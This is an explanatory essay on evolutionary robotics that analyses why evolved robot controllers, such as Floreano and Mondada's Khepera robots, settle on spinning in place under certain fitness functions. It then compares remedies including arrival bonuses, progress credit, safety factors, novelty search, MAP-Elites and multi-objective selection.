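Spinning was common at the start of the corridor experiment, even though the full score was used. Floreano and Mondada write that the best robots of the first generations moved straight at about 2 millimetres per second, while most of the others spent their trials spinning in place. The score can't have caused this, since those robots scored little or nothing. Random wheel speeds are a more likely cause.

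A robot moving at 2 millimetres per second covers less than 5 centimetres in its 24-second trial, and its V is 0.025. This still outscores a robot that spins perfectly in place, so selection could favour even this slow movement. By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove smoothly round the whole corridor without touching the walls or turning back. Over the remaining 50 generations, the only improvement was in their speed.

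The evolved robots never reached full speed, even when Floreano and Mondada continued the run to 200 generations. In the 1994 paper, the best robots peaked at 48 millimetres per second, or 60% of the maximum. Later accounts give a figure of about 70% or three quarters. Floreano and Mondada attribute the limit to the sensors, which the controller read only every 0.3 seconds. At full speed the robot would travel 24 millimetres between readings, and in the narrowest parts of the corridor a centred Khepera has only about 12 millimetres of clearance on each side.

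The researchers also tested some of the best controllers among unfamiliar objects, under different lighting and on other Kheperas. The robots still navigated without touching anything, so their straight driving didn't depend on the details of one corridor.

### A battery in place of the straightness factor

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada went back to V(1 − i), the score that had produced circling. They wanted to see whether a simple score could lead to more complex behaviour if the robot had needs of its own and a richer environment. They noted that without the straightness factor, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in a place far from the walls, and they also mentioned circling at full speed in the middle of the arena.

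The arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres, with a light tower in one corner. Under the tower, a black patch with a radius of 8 centimetres served as a recharging area. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the patch recharged it instantly. A trial ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps at the latest. The score included no reward for reaching the patch, and the robot earned no points while it was there.

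The network was larger than the one used in the corridor, with 12 inputs, five intermediate units and 102 evolved numbers. Its inputs were the proximity sensors, the brightness of the floor, the battery level and two light readings. The population was 100 controllers. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery because the run would have taken about six years with the real one. With the simulated battery, 240 generations took ten days.

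The robots learned to recharge. Mondada and Floreano report that the best ones reached the 150-step limit after about 150 generations, and that the robot they analysed at the end spent about 90% of its time outside the recharging area. It crossed the arena at nearly full speed, turned at walls and went back to the corner only when its battery was almost empty. The 1996 paper puts the remaining charge on its return at about 10%, while Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives about 2%.

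One test ran the same controller with a full battery and with a nearly empty one, from four starting points equally far from the charger. With a full battery the robot avoided the recharging area, and with a low one it drove straight towards it. From a few starting positions it missed the area on its first approach, usually by a few millimetres and at most by 3 centimetres.

The evolved robot still turned on the spot when this was useful. It made its sharpest turns at walls, running one wheel at full speed forwards and the other at full speed backwards, and it also turned on the spot to leave the charger. It would have scored zero at those moments under the 1994 formula. When the researchers switched off the light, the robot drove in a circle for its last 18 steps, which they interpret as a likely search for the light. Someone who saw only those steps could easily take them for the circling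 in the preliminary runs.

### Why spinning lost

The software added up a robot's points over its life and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lasted. A robot that spins away from the charger runs out of power after 50 steps. Even if it earned a perfect 1 at every step, its final score would be

50 / 150 = 0.33

One recharge just before the battery runs out raises the maximum score to 0.67, and two raise it to 1. A robot that spins on the charger keeps its battery full but earns no points.

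A robot that survives all 150 steps beats the best possible spinning robot if it averages more than one third of a point per step. If it spends 10% of its time on the recharging area, it must average 0.37 the rest of the time. The evolved robot ran at nearly full speed most of the time, so its strongest sensor reading would have had to average about 0.6 for its score to fall below 0.37. This seems unlikely because the sensors detect objects in the arena only within 4 or 5 centimetres.

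The 1996 paper reports the best fitness only as a curve, on a scale that runs to 0.5. Scores were still rising when the experiment ended. Floreano and Mondada estimate that the highest achievable score was 0.7, given the robot's feasible top speed and the arena's characteristics. This is about twice the highest score possible for a robot that never recharges.

The battery limited spinning only because its life was short compared with the trial. If it had lasted 105 steps, a perfect spinning robot could have scored 105/150 = 0.7, equal to the estimated maximum. The Khepera's real battery lasts about 40 minutes and a 150-step trial takes about a minute, so the real battery would not have limited spinning.

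It also mattered that the score was a total. If the software had divided each robot's points by the number of steps it survived, the spinning robot would have scored up to 1 despite running out of power early, and recharging would not have raised a robot's score. Like the homing experiment, the 2020 paper adds up the points for the steps a robot takes and divides by the maximum number of steps.

### How travelling could get started

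The ceiling of one third applies to every robot that fails to recharge, including those that travel. A first-generation robot that drives around without finding the charger has the same 50 steps as a spinning one, and it loses points whenever it gets close to a wall. Travelling could score higher than spinning only if some robots recharged by accident.

The recharging area, in one corner of the arena, covered about 50 square centimetres, or less than 3% of the floor. A robot that spun in place outside this area could not reach it. But a Khepera at full speed travels about 1.5 metres on one battery charge, more than three times the length of the arena, so a robot that kept moving around had a fair chance of crossing the recharging area.

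As a rough calculation, suppose a travelling robot averages m points per step and recharges once, at the last moment, in a fraction p of its trials. Its average total is 50m(1 + p), compared with 50 for a perfect spinning robot. At m = 0.7, it must recharge in at least 43% of its trials to score higher, and more often if it recharges early, since it then gains fewer than 50 extra steps. But early spinning robots were probably much worse than perfect, because all the network's weights started between −0.5 and 0.5, which tends to keep the outputs near the value for no motion and the wheels slow.

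Seth repeated the homing experiment in simulation in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, and his results suggest that a robot needs few skills beyond travelling to find the charger. He compared six robots evolved in simulations with a lot of random variation, or noise, and six evolved with very little. The low-noise robots only drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which regularly brought them back to the charger. Removing the light made no obvious difference to their paths. The high-noise robots did use the light, and they searched the corner when Seth took away the charger.

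Seth's runs don't test whether the battery prevents spinning, though. He describes V as a vector average, in which opposite wheel speeds cancel, so a spinning robot would have scored zero with or without a battery. Floreano and Mondada's remark that spinning would score reasonably well makes sense only if V doesn't depend on the direction in which each wheel turns.

Floreano and Mondada also did not run the homing arena without a battery, which would have been the most direct test of the battery's effect. Their preliminary runs used the same formula and produced circling, but the homing experiment changed the arena, the sensors and the network in addition to adding the battery. The arithmetic gives good reason to think that the battery made the difference, but it doesn't rule out the other changes.

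Once the robots had learned to recharge, they could adapt to a new layout. Floreano left the charger in place, moved the light to each of the other three corners in turn, and restarted evolution from the final population. The best robots took at most about 20 generations to regain their earlier performance. These populations already contained controllers that used the light to find a particular corner, which is a much better starting point than random weights.

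When Floreano and Mondada placed small round obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robot never learned to return to the charger regularly. In another experiment, which took almost 1,000 hours, they added the obstacles only after the robot had learned to recharge. Even the best robots then reached the charger from only a few starting positions. A robot that seldom recharges is mostly limited to a score of one third again, and spinning robots can do nearly as well. Floreano and Mondada don't say whether any of these robots went back to spinning.

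## Why evolution can settle on spinning when reaching the goal scores more

Evolution may produce a population of spinning robots because spinning is the best available strategy under the chosen weights. It may also do so when reaching the goal would score higher, if the search never finds a robot that reaches it. Spinning is then a local optimum, which means it scores better than all small variations of it, though a better solution exists further away. The robots look the same in both cases, but the first problem requires new weights, while the second may require a different selection method or a better starting population.

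### Scoring a controller that reaches the goal

To find out which it is, the designer can score a controller that reliably reaches the goal, such as a hand-written one, with the same fitness function and trials as the spinning robot. If it scores better, spinning isn't the best solution and the search is stuck. If it scores worse, the result is less conclusive, since another goal-reaching controller might still beat spinning. In the worked example with a collision weight of 0.1, the clumsy robot scores worse than the spinning one but the average robot scores better, so a designer who tested only the clumsy robot would wrongly blame the weights.

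The hand-written controller should also use the same sensors as the evolved ones, because a robot with a map may succeed where no robot without one could. Singh and Makhabel wrote a suitable controller to compare with their trained maze program. It reads the same eight distance measurements as the trained program, turns toward the goal, slows down and turns near walls, and steers toward the middle of corridors.

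Singh and Makhabel kept the wall penalty moderate because a program trained with too strong a penalty avoids walls entirely and never learns to go through the gaps. Their figures for the trained program provide a rough test of whether the scoring or the search causes this failure. The program took about 350 steps and touched a wall in fewer than 5% of them, so at 0.5 points for each of those steps it lost less than 9 points. With a penalty ten times as high, it would lose less than 90, well below the 150 or so that it earned for solving the maze. It would still score far more than a program that stays away from the walls, so if training failed at that penalty, the search would be at fault. Singh and Makhabel don't say how strong a penalty is too strong.

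In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to find a spot from which it could see a target. During training, the robot often rotated in place until time ran out after 100 steps, because it could collect up to 0.2 points per step for facing the target without going anywhere.

The published reward gives 10 points for success, subtracts 10 for a crash or timeout, and subtracts 0.05 per step. A robot that stays in place and always faces the target would end with about 5 points. A successful robot gets about 15, with 10 for success and about 5 for covering the average distance of 2.1 metres, before the smaller amounts for time and heading. Reaching the viewpoint therefore scores more than rotating, and the robot was stuck at a local optimum.

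Training could get stuck on rotating because a robot that crashes halfway gets about −7 points, so a robot that either succeeds or crashes halfway has to succeed in about 55% of its trials to beat rotating. In the strictest test, which allowed no collisions, a random program succeeded in 5.5% of trials. Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty for staying in one place, which they found particularly effective for escaping local optima. Without the heading reward, rotating until the timeout would have scored about −15, less than crashing, so the collision penalty didn't cause the rotation.

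The test could also help explain why the simulated robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* collided in every trial when collisions ended the trial. The paper describes this as a failure to learn, but the step penalty may have made colliding the better strategy. Scoring a known safe path under the same reward would show which explanation is right.

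### How many trials the comparison needs

Collision counts vary from trial to trial, while a robot spinning in a clear spot always has zero, so a few trials can put the wrong robot ahead. Suppose a robot needs 40% of the time limit and averages two independent collisions per trial. At a collision weight of 0.25, its average cost is 0.9 (0.4 for time plus 0.5 for collisions), so it should beat the spinning robot's 1.0. It should lose if the weight is 0.5, because its average cost rises to 1.4.

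| Trials averaged | Chance that it wrongly loses (weight 0.25) | Chance that it wrongly wins (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 100 | less than 1% | less than 1% |

Real collisions probably make this worse, since they tend to come in bursts. A robot can get wedged in a corner and collide dozens of times in one trial, then have no collisions in the next.

If every trial begins in front of an open door, a robot that only drives straight ahead can reach the goal without touching anything. Wahde's chapter *Evolutionary robotics* warns that evolution will quickly adapt to a single starting position, and cites an experiment by Miglino and colleagues that avoided this by starting each controller from ten random positions.

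The highest score in a generation is especially unreliable, because the top scorer among 100 controllers was probably lucky. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen scored every controller in 10 simulations, then tested the best of each generation in 100 more. A designer comparing a hand-written controller with a spinning one should test each in about 100 simulations.

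### How selection removes the robots that travel

With a collision weight of 0.1, the average robot in the worked example scores higher than the spinning one, but the first generation is unlikely to contain a robot that good. Most early robots that travel run into things and never reach the goal, so they score lower than any spinning robot.

Suppose that five of the first 100 robots spin, that all the others travel in this way, and that the algorithm selects parents in tournaments of two. A travelling robot can then become a parent only if both robots in its tournament travel. Ignoring mutation, the share of spinning robots rises from 5% to 56% after four generations and 96% after six. With tournaments of seven, the share passes 90% after two generations. The TurtleBot controllers of Leopardi and colleagues took about 30 generations to deliver one object regularly, so spinning robots could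 take over long before any robot learned a task that hard.

An early robot occasionally reaches the goal. It then has the best score in its generation and may have many offspring, but if it succeeded because of a lucky starting position, most of those offspring will fail in their own trials.

Once nearly all the robots spin, new ones have to come from mutations of spinning robots. The smallest mutations don't change the score, because the robot drives in a slightly larger circle and still touches nothing. If a Khepera spins 20 centimetres from a wall with its wheels at full speed in opposite directions, one wheel would have to change from full reverse to about half speed forward before the circle reached the wall. The robot could then hit the wall on every lap, about seven times in a minute, which would raise its penalty from 1.0 to 1.7.

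To do better than spinning, a robot has to avoid obstacles and find the goal. A mutant that avoids obstacles but never reaches the goal has a cost of exactly 1.0, the same as a spinning robot. One that heads for the goal but hits things on the way and runs out of time scores worse than both. Neither skill improves the score until the robot has enough of both to reach the goal, and a mutation that slightly changes three or four connections is unlikely to produce them together. The simulated flies of Tehrani-Saleh and Adami probably got stuck in a similar way when the collision penalty was high.

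### The bootstrap problem and deception

One way a score can fail to guide the search is the bootstrap problem. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) defines this as every member of the first population getting the minimum score, so selection can't favor any of them. This would happen if robots earned points only for reaching the goal and none of them reached it. According to Gomes and colleagues, evolution then drifts through an uninteresting part of the possible solutions.

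Deception occurs when differences in score lead the search away from the best solution. According to Gomes and colleagues, this typically happens when the score doesn't adequately reward the intermediate steps toward that solution.

If robots are scored on a weighted sum of time and collisions and no early robot reaches the goal, they all get the same time penalty. Their scores then differ only in collision counts, which favour spinning. Scoring on time alone would give every robot in the first generation the same score, but it wouldn't push the population toward spinning.

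Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche (2009), in *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots*, describe nearly the same trap for a score that counts only collisions. The best way to minimise the count is not to move. Even if the robot has to move, they write, turning round in a safe area is simpler than risking the approach to obstacles and then learning to use the sensors. A robot that travels skilfully would also have no collisions, so the two would tie, and the outcome would depend on how easily evolution finds each one. Doncieux and colleagues offer this as a well-known example and report no experiment on it. They consider it easy to tell robots that solve a task from those that don't, but much harder to rank the failures so that selection makes useful progress.

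Ranking the failures by how close they get to the goal can also be deceptive. *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010) notes that scoring a maze robot by its straight-line distance to the target traps it in many local optima. Singh and Makhabel's S-shaped maze is only 2 metres from end to end, but its shortest route is about 4.8 metres long. They explain that a simple distance reward makes the program walk straight toward the goal and press against the nearest wall. *GLST* (2026), a navigation method, rewards the robot each time it gets closer to the goal than before. Its designers acknowledge that the robot may keep collecting these rewards even when what it senses already suggests that the direction is poor.

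### Robots sharing a charging station

The swarm experiment by Gomes and colleagues shows how often an evolutionary search can get stuck even when other runs score almost perfectly under the same scoring rule. Five simulated robots shared an arena 3 metres square, with a charging station in the middle that held only one robot at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units per second with its motors off or 10 with both at full speed. A robot that stopped inside the station gained 100 units per second. A trial lasted 250 seconds, so every robot had to recharge at least once to survive.

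The score was

F = 0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy as a share of capacity)

The researchers included the energy term because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive in any of their ten trials. Without this term, most of the first population would have scored zero, which is known as the bootstrap problem.

Gomes and colleagues ran evolution 30 times with this score, for 400 generations each. Ten runs came close to the maximum. Another ten never scored much higher than the initial random population. These failed runs showed two patterns. In one, the robots moved slowly in small circles until one of them detected the station, drove in and stayed there, while the other four ran out of energy. In the other, all the robots stayed almost still until they ran out of energy.

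The energy term partly explains this. A robot that never recharges lasts 100 seconds at full speed and 200 seconds at rest. Its energy averages 20% of capacity over the trial at full speed and 40% at rest, so stopping all five robots raises the score from 0.02 to 0.04. Keeping one robot alive adds 0.18, nine times that gain. But evolution can slow the wheels with small changes, while survival requires a robot to find the station and stop in it. Slower robots are also less likely to come across the station.

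The successful runs indicate that the others got stuck, because they reached far higher values on the same score. The cause was energy, though, and the score included neither a collision count nor a task time. The experiment therefore supports the general explanation of how a search gets stuck, but it doesn't show how heavy a collision penalty has to be to have this effect.

### Selecting for new behaviour

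Gomes and colleagues compared these runs with novelty search, a method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008. Novelty search selects controllers that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they do the task. The designer describes each controller's behaviour with a few numbers, and the algorithm stores some past behaviours in an archive. A controller's novelty score is the average distance between its behaviour and those of its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population. This experiment used 15 neighbours. The first robots to circle slowly count as novel, but once there have been many similar ones, circling gets a low novelty score.

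Novelty search using two numbers, the share of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, consistently found good solutions in which four or five robots survived. Its best scores were significantly higher than those of the runs that selected for F, even though the researchers used its scores only to compare results and not for selection.

Novelty search did significantly worse when Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and distance from the station to the two numbers describing each behaviour. It explored many combinations of speed and distance in which no robot or only one survived. Using too few numbers can also cause problems, because very different behaviours then look the same. With only the two numbers, for example, they less often found robots that waited almost motionless between charges to save energy. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary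 Swarm Robotics* (2013) adds that choosing how to describe behaviour introduces human bias.

Two methods combined novelty search with selection for the score. One added score and novelty, with 75% of the weight on novelty. The other selected for novelty only among controllers above a minimum score that rose during the run. Both did significantly better than novelty search alone when the description had four numbers, and about equally well when it had two.

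Novelty search wasn't necessary in a second task, in which seven robots had to gather in one place. Selection by score reached about the same final results as the best version of novelty search. But about 40% of the controllers it produced along the way fell into groups in which the robots stood still or moved randomly, compared with 10% for novelty search with one of the descriptions.

For the spinning robot, a natural description of behaviour would be where the robot ends up relative to its starting point. Robots that spin in place all end where they started, so they would soon stop counting as new, while a robot that crosses the room would count as new even if it hit several obstacles on the way. Describing behaviour by collision count would probably work badly. Spinning robots would still be alike, but a robot could count as new simply by colliding more often than any before it.

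Describing behaviour by final position ignores collisions, though, so two robots that reach the goal count as equally new even if one has no collisions and the other has ten. MAP-Elites, a related method, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the controller with the best score in each. If each cell covers a small range of final positions, a spinning robot competes only with others that end near the same place, and a robot that reaches the goal without collisions replaces one that reaches it with ten.

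### Recent results in deceptive mazes

Selection by score alone still gets stuck in simple mazes in recent experiments. In *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025) tested several methods in Kheperax, which simulates a Khepera-like robot. The robot's score depended on its distance from the goal, with 0 the best possible. After a million trials, the median best score was about −12 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 0 for MAP-Elites, which used the robot's final position.

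They also tried MAP-Elites with other descriptions of behaviour. It solved the maze within 200,000 trials using final positions, and in about 900,000 using average readings from the distance sensors. A description based on the share of time the robot's bumpers were touching something was ineffective. This supports the concern about collision counts, although the study did not count separate collisions.

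Coiffard and colleagues were mainly interested in a method called AURORA, which learns its own description of the robot's behavior from recorded sensor data. It also solved the maze, but needed 1.5 times as many trials as MAP-Elites using final positions. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, no method had a median score of 0. The best median was about −3, compared with −16 for the genetic algorithm.

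In *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report less reliable results for the older methods. They ran each method ten times on each of six tasks in Kheperax mazes. Novelty search found a path to the goal in 10% to 80% of runs, depending on the task, and MAP-Elites did so in 0% to 30%. Their own method searches two related mazes at once, exchanges controllers between them and steers the two searches toward different kinds of controller. It succeeded in all runs on five tasks and in 90% of runs on the other.

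The poor results for MAP-Elites contrast with those of Coiffard and colleagues. The two studies used different software and settings, and Liu and colleagues also varied the mazes, starting points and targets, so it's hard to say what caused the difference. It does suggest that keeping a variety of behaviours doesn't guarantee finding the goal. The deception in both studies came from walls between the robot and the goal, so neither shows how well these methods would work when a collision penalty discourages travelling. Under such a penalty, the warning about limited exploration in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* still applies to any method that relies heavily on the score for selection.

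## Changes to scoring and selection that remove the incentive

Novelty search changes which robots become parents, but not the score that the designer's formula gives a spinning robot. A designer can also change the formula so that spinning no longer outranks travelling with a few bumps. Most such changes either create a new way to score well without doing the task or require the designer to decide more in advance.

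### Retuning the weights

The simplest remedy is to lower b, the weight on collisions, until b/a falls below the break-even ratio of the travelling robots. This reduces their total penalty and leaves the spinning robot's at a. However, it also weakens selection against collisions. At b = 0.01, where even the clumsy robot in the worked example beat the spinning one, six extra collisions add only 0.06 to a robot's total penalty, so a robot would rank higher if it saved 7% of the time limit by having six more collisions.

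In a 2004 experiment with six real robots, Simões and Barone penalised collisions fairly lightly. Nelson and colleagues describe the scoring rules. Each robot started with 4,096 points, gained 10 for every second of forward movement and lost 10 for every collision while driving forward. It also lost 30 whenever it drove forward for less than 15 seconds at a stretch. A robot that only spun would have kept its 4,096 points, and one with long clear runs would easily have beaten it. But a run that ended in a collision after t seconds, with t below 15, changed the score by 10t − 40, so a robot that hit something every three seconds would have lost 10 points each time and ranked below the spinning one. Controllers that could maximise this score evolved within 200 generations.

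The range of weights that works can be narrow. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved simulated robots in a looping maze modelled on Floreano and Mondada's corridor. One of their scores was the weighted sum

γ × motion + (1 − γ) × clearance

The motion measure is high when the robot drives fast and straight, and the clearance measure is high when nothing is near its sensors. Evolution was run 20 times for each of five values of γ. At 0.2, it got stuck on robots that stayed away from obstacles but didn't navigate. At 0.6 and 0.8, it mainly produced fast robots that didn't avoid obstacles. Only 0.4 and 0.5 produced robots that did well on both measures.

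Their formula for motion multiplies the average wheel speed by one minus the difference between the two wheel speeds, both scaled from 0 to 1. A robot spinning in place at full wheel speed scores 0, but at half speed both factors are 0.5, so it scores 0.25. As a constructed example, suppose the half-speed robot scores 0.9 for clearance, and a travelling robot scores 0.8 for motion and 0.6 for clearance. The spinning robot scores higher overall whenever γ is below about 0.35, which fits the result at 0.2. Trianni and López-Ibáñez don't say whether the robots that stayed clear of obstacles spun or stood still. Their score included neither task time nor a collision count.

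### A bonus for arriving

Suppose the designer subtracts a bonus B from the cost of every robot that reaches the goal. A travelling robot then has a cost of af + bc − B, and it beats the spinning robot if

a(1 − f) + B > bc

The spinning robot still has a cost of a. At b = 0.5, the average robot in the worked example has a cost of 1.4 and the spinning robot has a cost of 1.0, so any bonus above 0.4 puts the average robot ahead. The clumsy robot needs a bonus above 2.9. If the average robot arrives in only half its trials and still has two collisions per trial, it needs a bonus above 1.4.

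The bonus doesn't affect the ranking of two robots that always arrive, so evolution still favours the one with fewer collisions. It matters when robots differ in how often they arrive. With a bonus of 10, succeeding in one more trial out of ten is worth at least 1 point, as much as two collisions in every trial. A very large bonus can favour a robot that collides often but nearly always arrives over one that rarely collides but sometimes runs out of time.

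*Evolution of Plastic Learning in Spiking Networks via Memristive Connections* (2012) describes a simulated Khepera II that got a bonus of 2,500 points for reaching its goal. The bonus was about a fifth of the best possible score, 11,800, which the robot got for arriving after 700 time steps (about 22 seconds) without a collision. The software recalculated the score at every step and kept the highest value, so a collision after that peak would not have lowered the robot's score.

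A robot may also collect the same bonus repeatedly by leaving the goal and coming back. One of the two scores in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* rewards the robot for each target it touches. To stop the robot from returning to the same target, the software removes a target once the robot touches it and restores it only after the robot has touched all the others.

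Penalties for visiting the wrong place can restore the incentive to spin. In 2005, Capi and Doya evolved robots that had to visit three places in a fixed order. According to a survey by Nelson and colleagues, a robot gained a point for each visit in the right order and lost a point for each visit out of order. Under these two rules, a spinning robot would score zero and beat any robot with more wrong visits than right ones. Capi and Doya also gave −30 points to any robot that only spun in place. Successful controllers evolved after 50 generations. The extra rule suggests that Capi and Doya had seen spinning robots or expected them, though Nelson and colleagues don't say which. A robot could presumably avoid the penalty by driving a short way before spinning.

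### Credit for getting closer

Unlike an arrival bonus, credit for partial progress helps robots that never arrive, which may include the whole first generation. The designer can subtract gP from a robot's cost, where P is the share of the starting distance the robot has covered when the trial ends and g is a chosen weight. The spinning robot has P = 0, so its cost is still a. A robot that runs out of time on the way has a cost of a + bc − gP, so it beats the spinning robot if gP is greater than bc.

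The table compares the two remedies using invented numbers, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Lower costs are better.

| Robot | Original cost | With an arrival bonus of 1 | With a progress weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gets halfway, two collisions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Skilled | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A robot can exploit the progress credit by driving up to the first obstacle and spinning there. If it covers 30% of the distance without a collision, its total penalty is 0.1. A robot that gets another 20% of the way by bumping past the obstacle twice gains 0.6 in credit but loses 1.0 for the collisions, so it ranks lower. Spinning is still a local optimum, though it now happens closer to the goal. Walls can also make the credit deceptive, as in Singh and Makhabel's maze.

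Hoffmann and Pfister (1996) scored robots on progress and subtracted nothing for collisions. In the formula given by Nelson and colleagues, a robot that crashed scored the share of the time limit that had passed, and a robot that didn't crash scored the share of the distance it had covered. A robot that only spun would score zero, less than any robot that crashed. But a robot that spun until just before the time limit and then drove into a wall would score almost 1, nearly as much as one that reached the goal. After 30 generations, the evolved controllers reached the goal without a collision in about half their trials. Nelson and colleagues suggest that evolution may not have run for long enough. The high score for late crashes may also have contributed.

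Keymeulen and colleagues (1998) rewarded controllers for reaching the target, finding it quickly, and ending near it. Their score had no collision term, so spinning offered no advantage. They summed each controller's results over 64 trials from different starting positions, and the best controllers could find the target from all 64 positions in an arena with many walls. At 64 trials each, testing 20 controllers over 650 generations would take 832,000 trials.

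Two recent papers on inherited learning use a score based on distance and path length. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, and Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated robots made of jointed modules. Each robot had to visit two points in order, the first 1.41 metres from the start and the second another 1.41 metres on. Its score was

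distance between the targets reached + distance gained toward the next target − 0.1 × path length

The 2023 paper prints the indices in the middle term differently, but both papers give a maximum of about 2.54, for a robot that takes the shortest route. A robot that spins in place scores zero. One that heads for a target scores above zero if its path is less than ten times the distance by which it gets closer to the target. Each extra metre of path lowers the score by only 0.1 points. But a robot that wanders for 5 metres and ends up no closer scores −0.5, so it ranks below the spinning robot.

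In both studies, the best robots reached about 2.5. This isn't strong evidence that the score removes the incentive to spin, because the score included no collision penalty and the researchers had built in a steering rule. If the target was to the right, the robot slowed the joints on its right side, and likewise on the left. Evolution and learning had to produce a body and movements that worked with this rule, but they didn't have to discover turning toward the target.

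### Multiplying by a safety factor

Instead of subtracting collisions from progress, a designer can multiply progress by a factor that falls when the robot is unsafe. A robot that makes no progress then scores zero, however safe it is. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, used this method for small boats that had to travel to a waypoint together. For each boat and time step, they calculated the share of the starting distance that the boat had covered. They averaged this over all boats and steps and multiplied the result by

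S = 0.1 + 0.9 × min(3, m) / 3

where m is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. If they always stay at least 3 metres apart, S is 1. If two of them touch, it is 0.1.

A group that spins at the start scores 0 × 1 = 0. A group with an average progress of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 even if two boats touch, so it still wins. If S could fall to zero instead of stopping at 0.1, a group with a collision would score the same as one that never set off.

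The formula has weaknesses of its own:

- It can favour creeping. A group that keeps 3 metres apart and averages only 6% progress scores 0.06, more than a group that averages 50% and has a collision.
- Only the closest approach counts, so once two boats have touched, further collisions cost nothing.
- Progress is negative for boats that move away from the waypoint. A group that averages −0.5 scores −0.5 if it stays safe but −0.05 if two boats collide, so a collision improves its score.

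Treating negative progress as zero would fix the last problem, but groups that drift away would then tie with those that spin.

Duarte and colleagues evolved the controllers in simulation and tested the best three on eight real boats, each 60 centimetres long, in a semi-enclosed body of water in Lisbon. Every 60 seconds, the active waypoint changed to one 40 metres from the last. With all three controllers, the boats reached the waypoints and avoided collisions. After arriving, they moved slowly around the waypoint in concentric circles.

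A safety factor such as S makes spinning worthless only if the term it multiplies requires movement. In another task, each boat had to stay 20 metres from its nearest neighbour. The score again included S, but its main term rewarded keeping the right distance, so the boats had no reason to keep travelling. In simulation, they held their positions by moving in very small circles, with an average error of about 1 metre. The real boats made larger circles and drifted out of position. The best controller had an error of 2 metres, and the other two did considerably worse.

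Quinn and colleagues (2002) also multiplied progress by a collision factor when scoring three robots that had to move in formation. Nelson and colleagues report that this factor fell toward zero as collisions increased, and that the progress term compared the robots' current distance with their best so far. All 100 evolutionary runs eventually produced a controller that could do the task.

### Raising the collision weight in stages

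A designer can also start with a low collision weight and raise it as the robots improve. In the worked example, b could be 0.01 while the robots are clumsy, 0.1 once most are average and 0.5 once most are skilled. The best travelling robots at these stages would have costs of 0.96, 0.6 and 0.5, all below the spinning robot's 1.0. Raising b to 0.1 while the robots are still clumsy would increase the clumsy robot's cost to 1.5, and any spinning robots still in the population could take over.

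To avoid this, the designer can record task times and collisions in each generation and keep b below a(1 − f)/c for typical robots. The robots may still stop improving, because under the low weight they may have evolved to find their way by bumping along walls, which is hard to change through small mutations.

Nelson and colleagues describe several experiments that changed the score in stages, but none of these gradually increased the weight on collisions. The closest is by Filliat and colleagues (1999), who evolved a six-legged robot to walk and then to avoid obstacles. The first stage rewarded distance and leg activity. The second rewarded the distance the robot covered before it hit something, so a collision stopped it from earning more points but didn't take any away. A robot turning on the spot would score zero in the second stage, but if distance means the length of the path, a robot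 could score well by circling in an open area.

Changing the environment has a similar effect. Fewer obstacles lower c, so the designer can leave b unchanged. Miglino and colleagues (1998) evolved robots for 200 generations in an arena with one simple wall, then for another 200 in an arena with a dead end, where the robot had to back away from the goal before reaching it. In a later comparison, Nelson and Grant found no clear advantage in making the environment harder in steps.

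Both approaches require the designer to plan a route from easy tasks to the final one. Nelson and colleagues warn that this may restrict what evolution can find, and that the designer may not be able to work out such a route for difficult tasks.

### Scoring only success

The designer could stop scoring time and collisions and instead give 1 point for reaching the goal within the time limit and 0 for failing. A spinning robot then scores zero, but so does every other robot that fails, which can cause the bootstrap problem. Robots that arrive after fifty collisions also score the same as those that arrive after none. Counting only collision-free arrivals fixes this, but a robot that collides once then scores zero, the same as one that spins.

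Nelson and Grant (2006) evolved controllers for teams of robots that competed to find each other's goal in a maze. A controller got 1.5 points for a win, −0.5 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Two teams that spun in place would draw and get −0.5 each, while a controller that won half its games and lost the rest would average 0.25. To get past the first generations, they used a second score. If no controller in the population could win a game, the software instead scored how far the robots travelled, with deductions for getting stuck and for excessive motor commands. This score brings back some of the designer's assumptions, but only until one controller wins a game. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-written ones.

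### Selecting on several objectives at once

Every method so far gives each robot a single score, whereas selection on several objectives keeps the measures separate. One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of robots that no other robot dominates.

Suppose the measures are task time and collision count, and the population contains only clumsy and spinning robots. Both are on the Pareto front, because the clumsy robots are faster and the spinning ones have fewer collisions. If average robots appear, they dominate the clumsy ones, and skilled robots then dominate the average ones. The spinning robots stay on the front until a robot reaches the goal before the time limit with no collisions.

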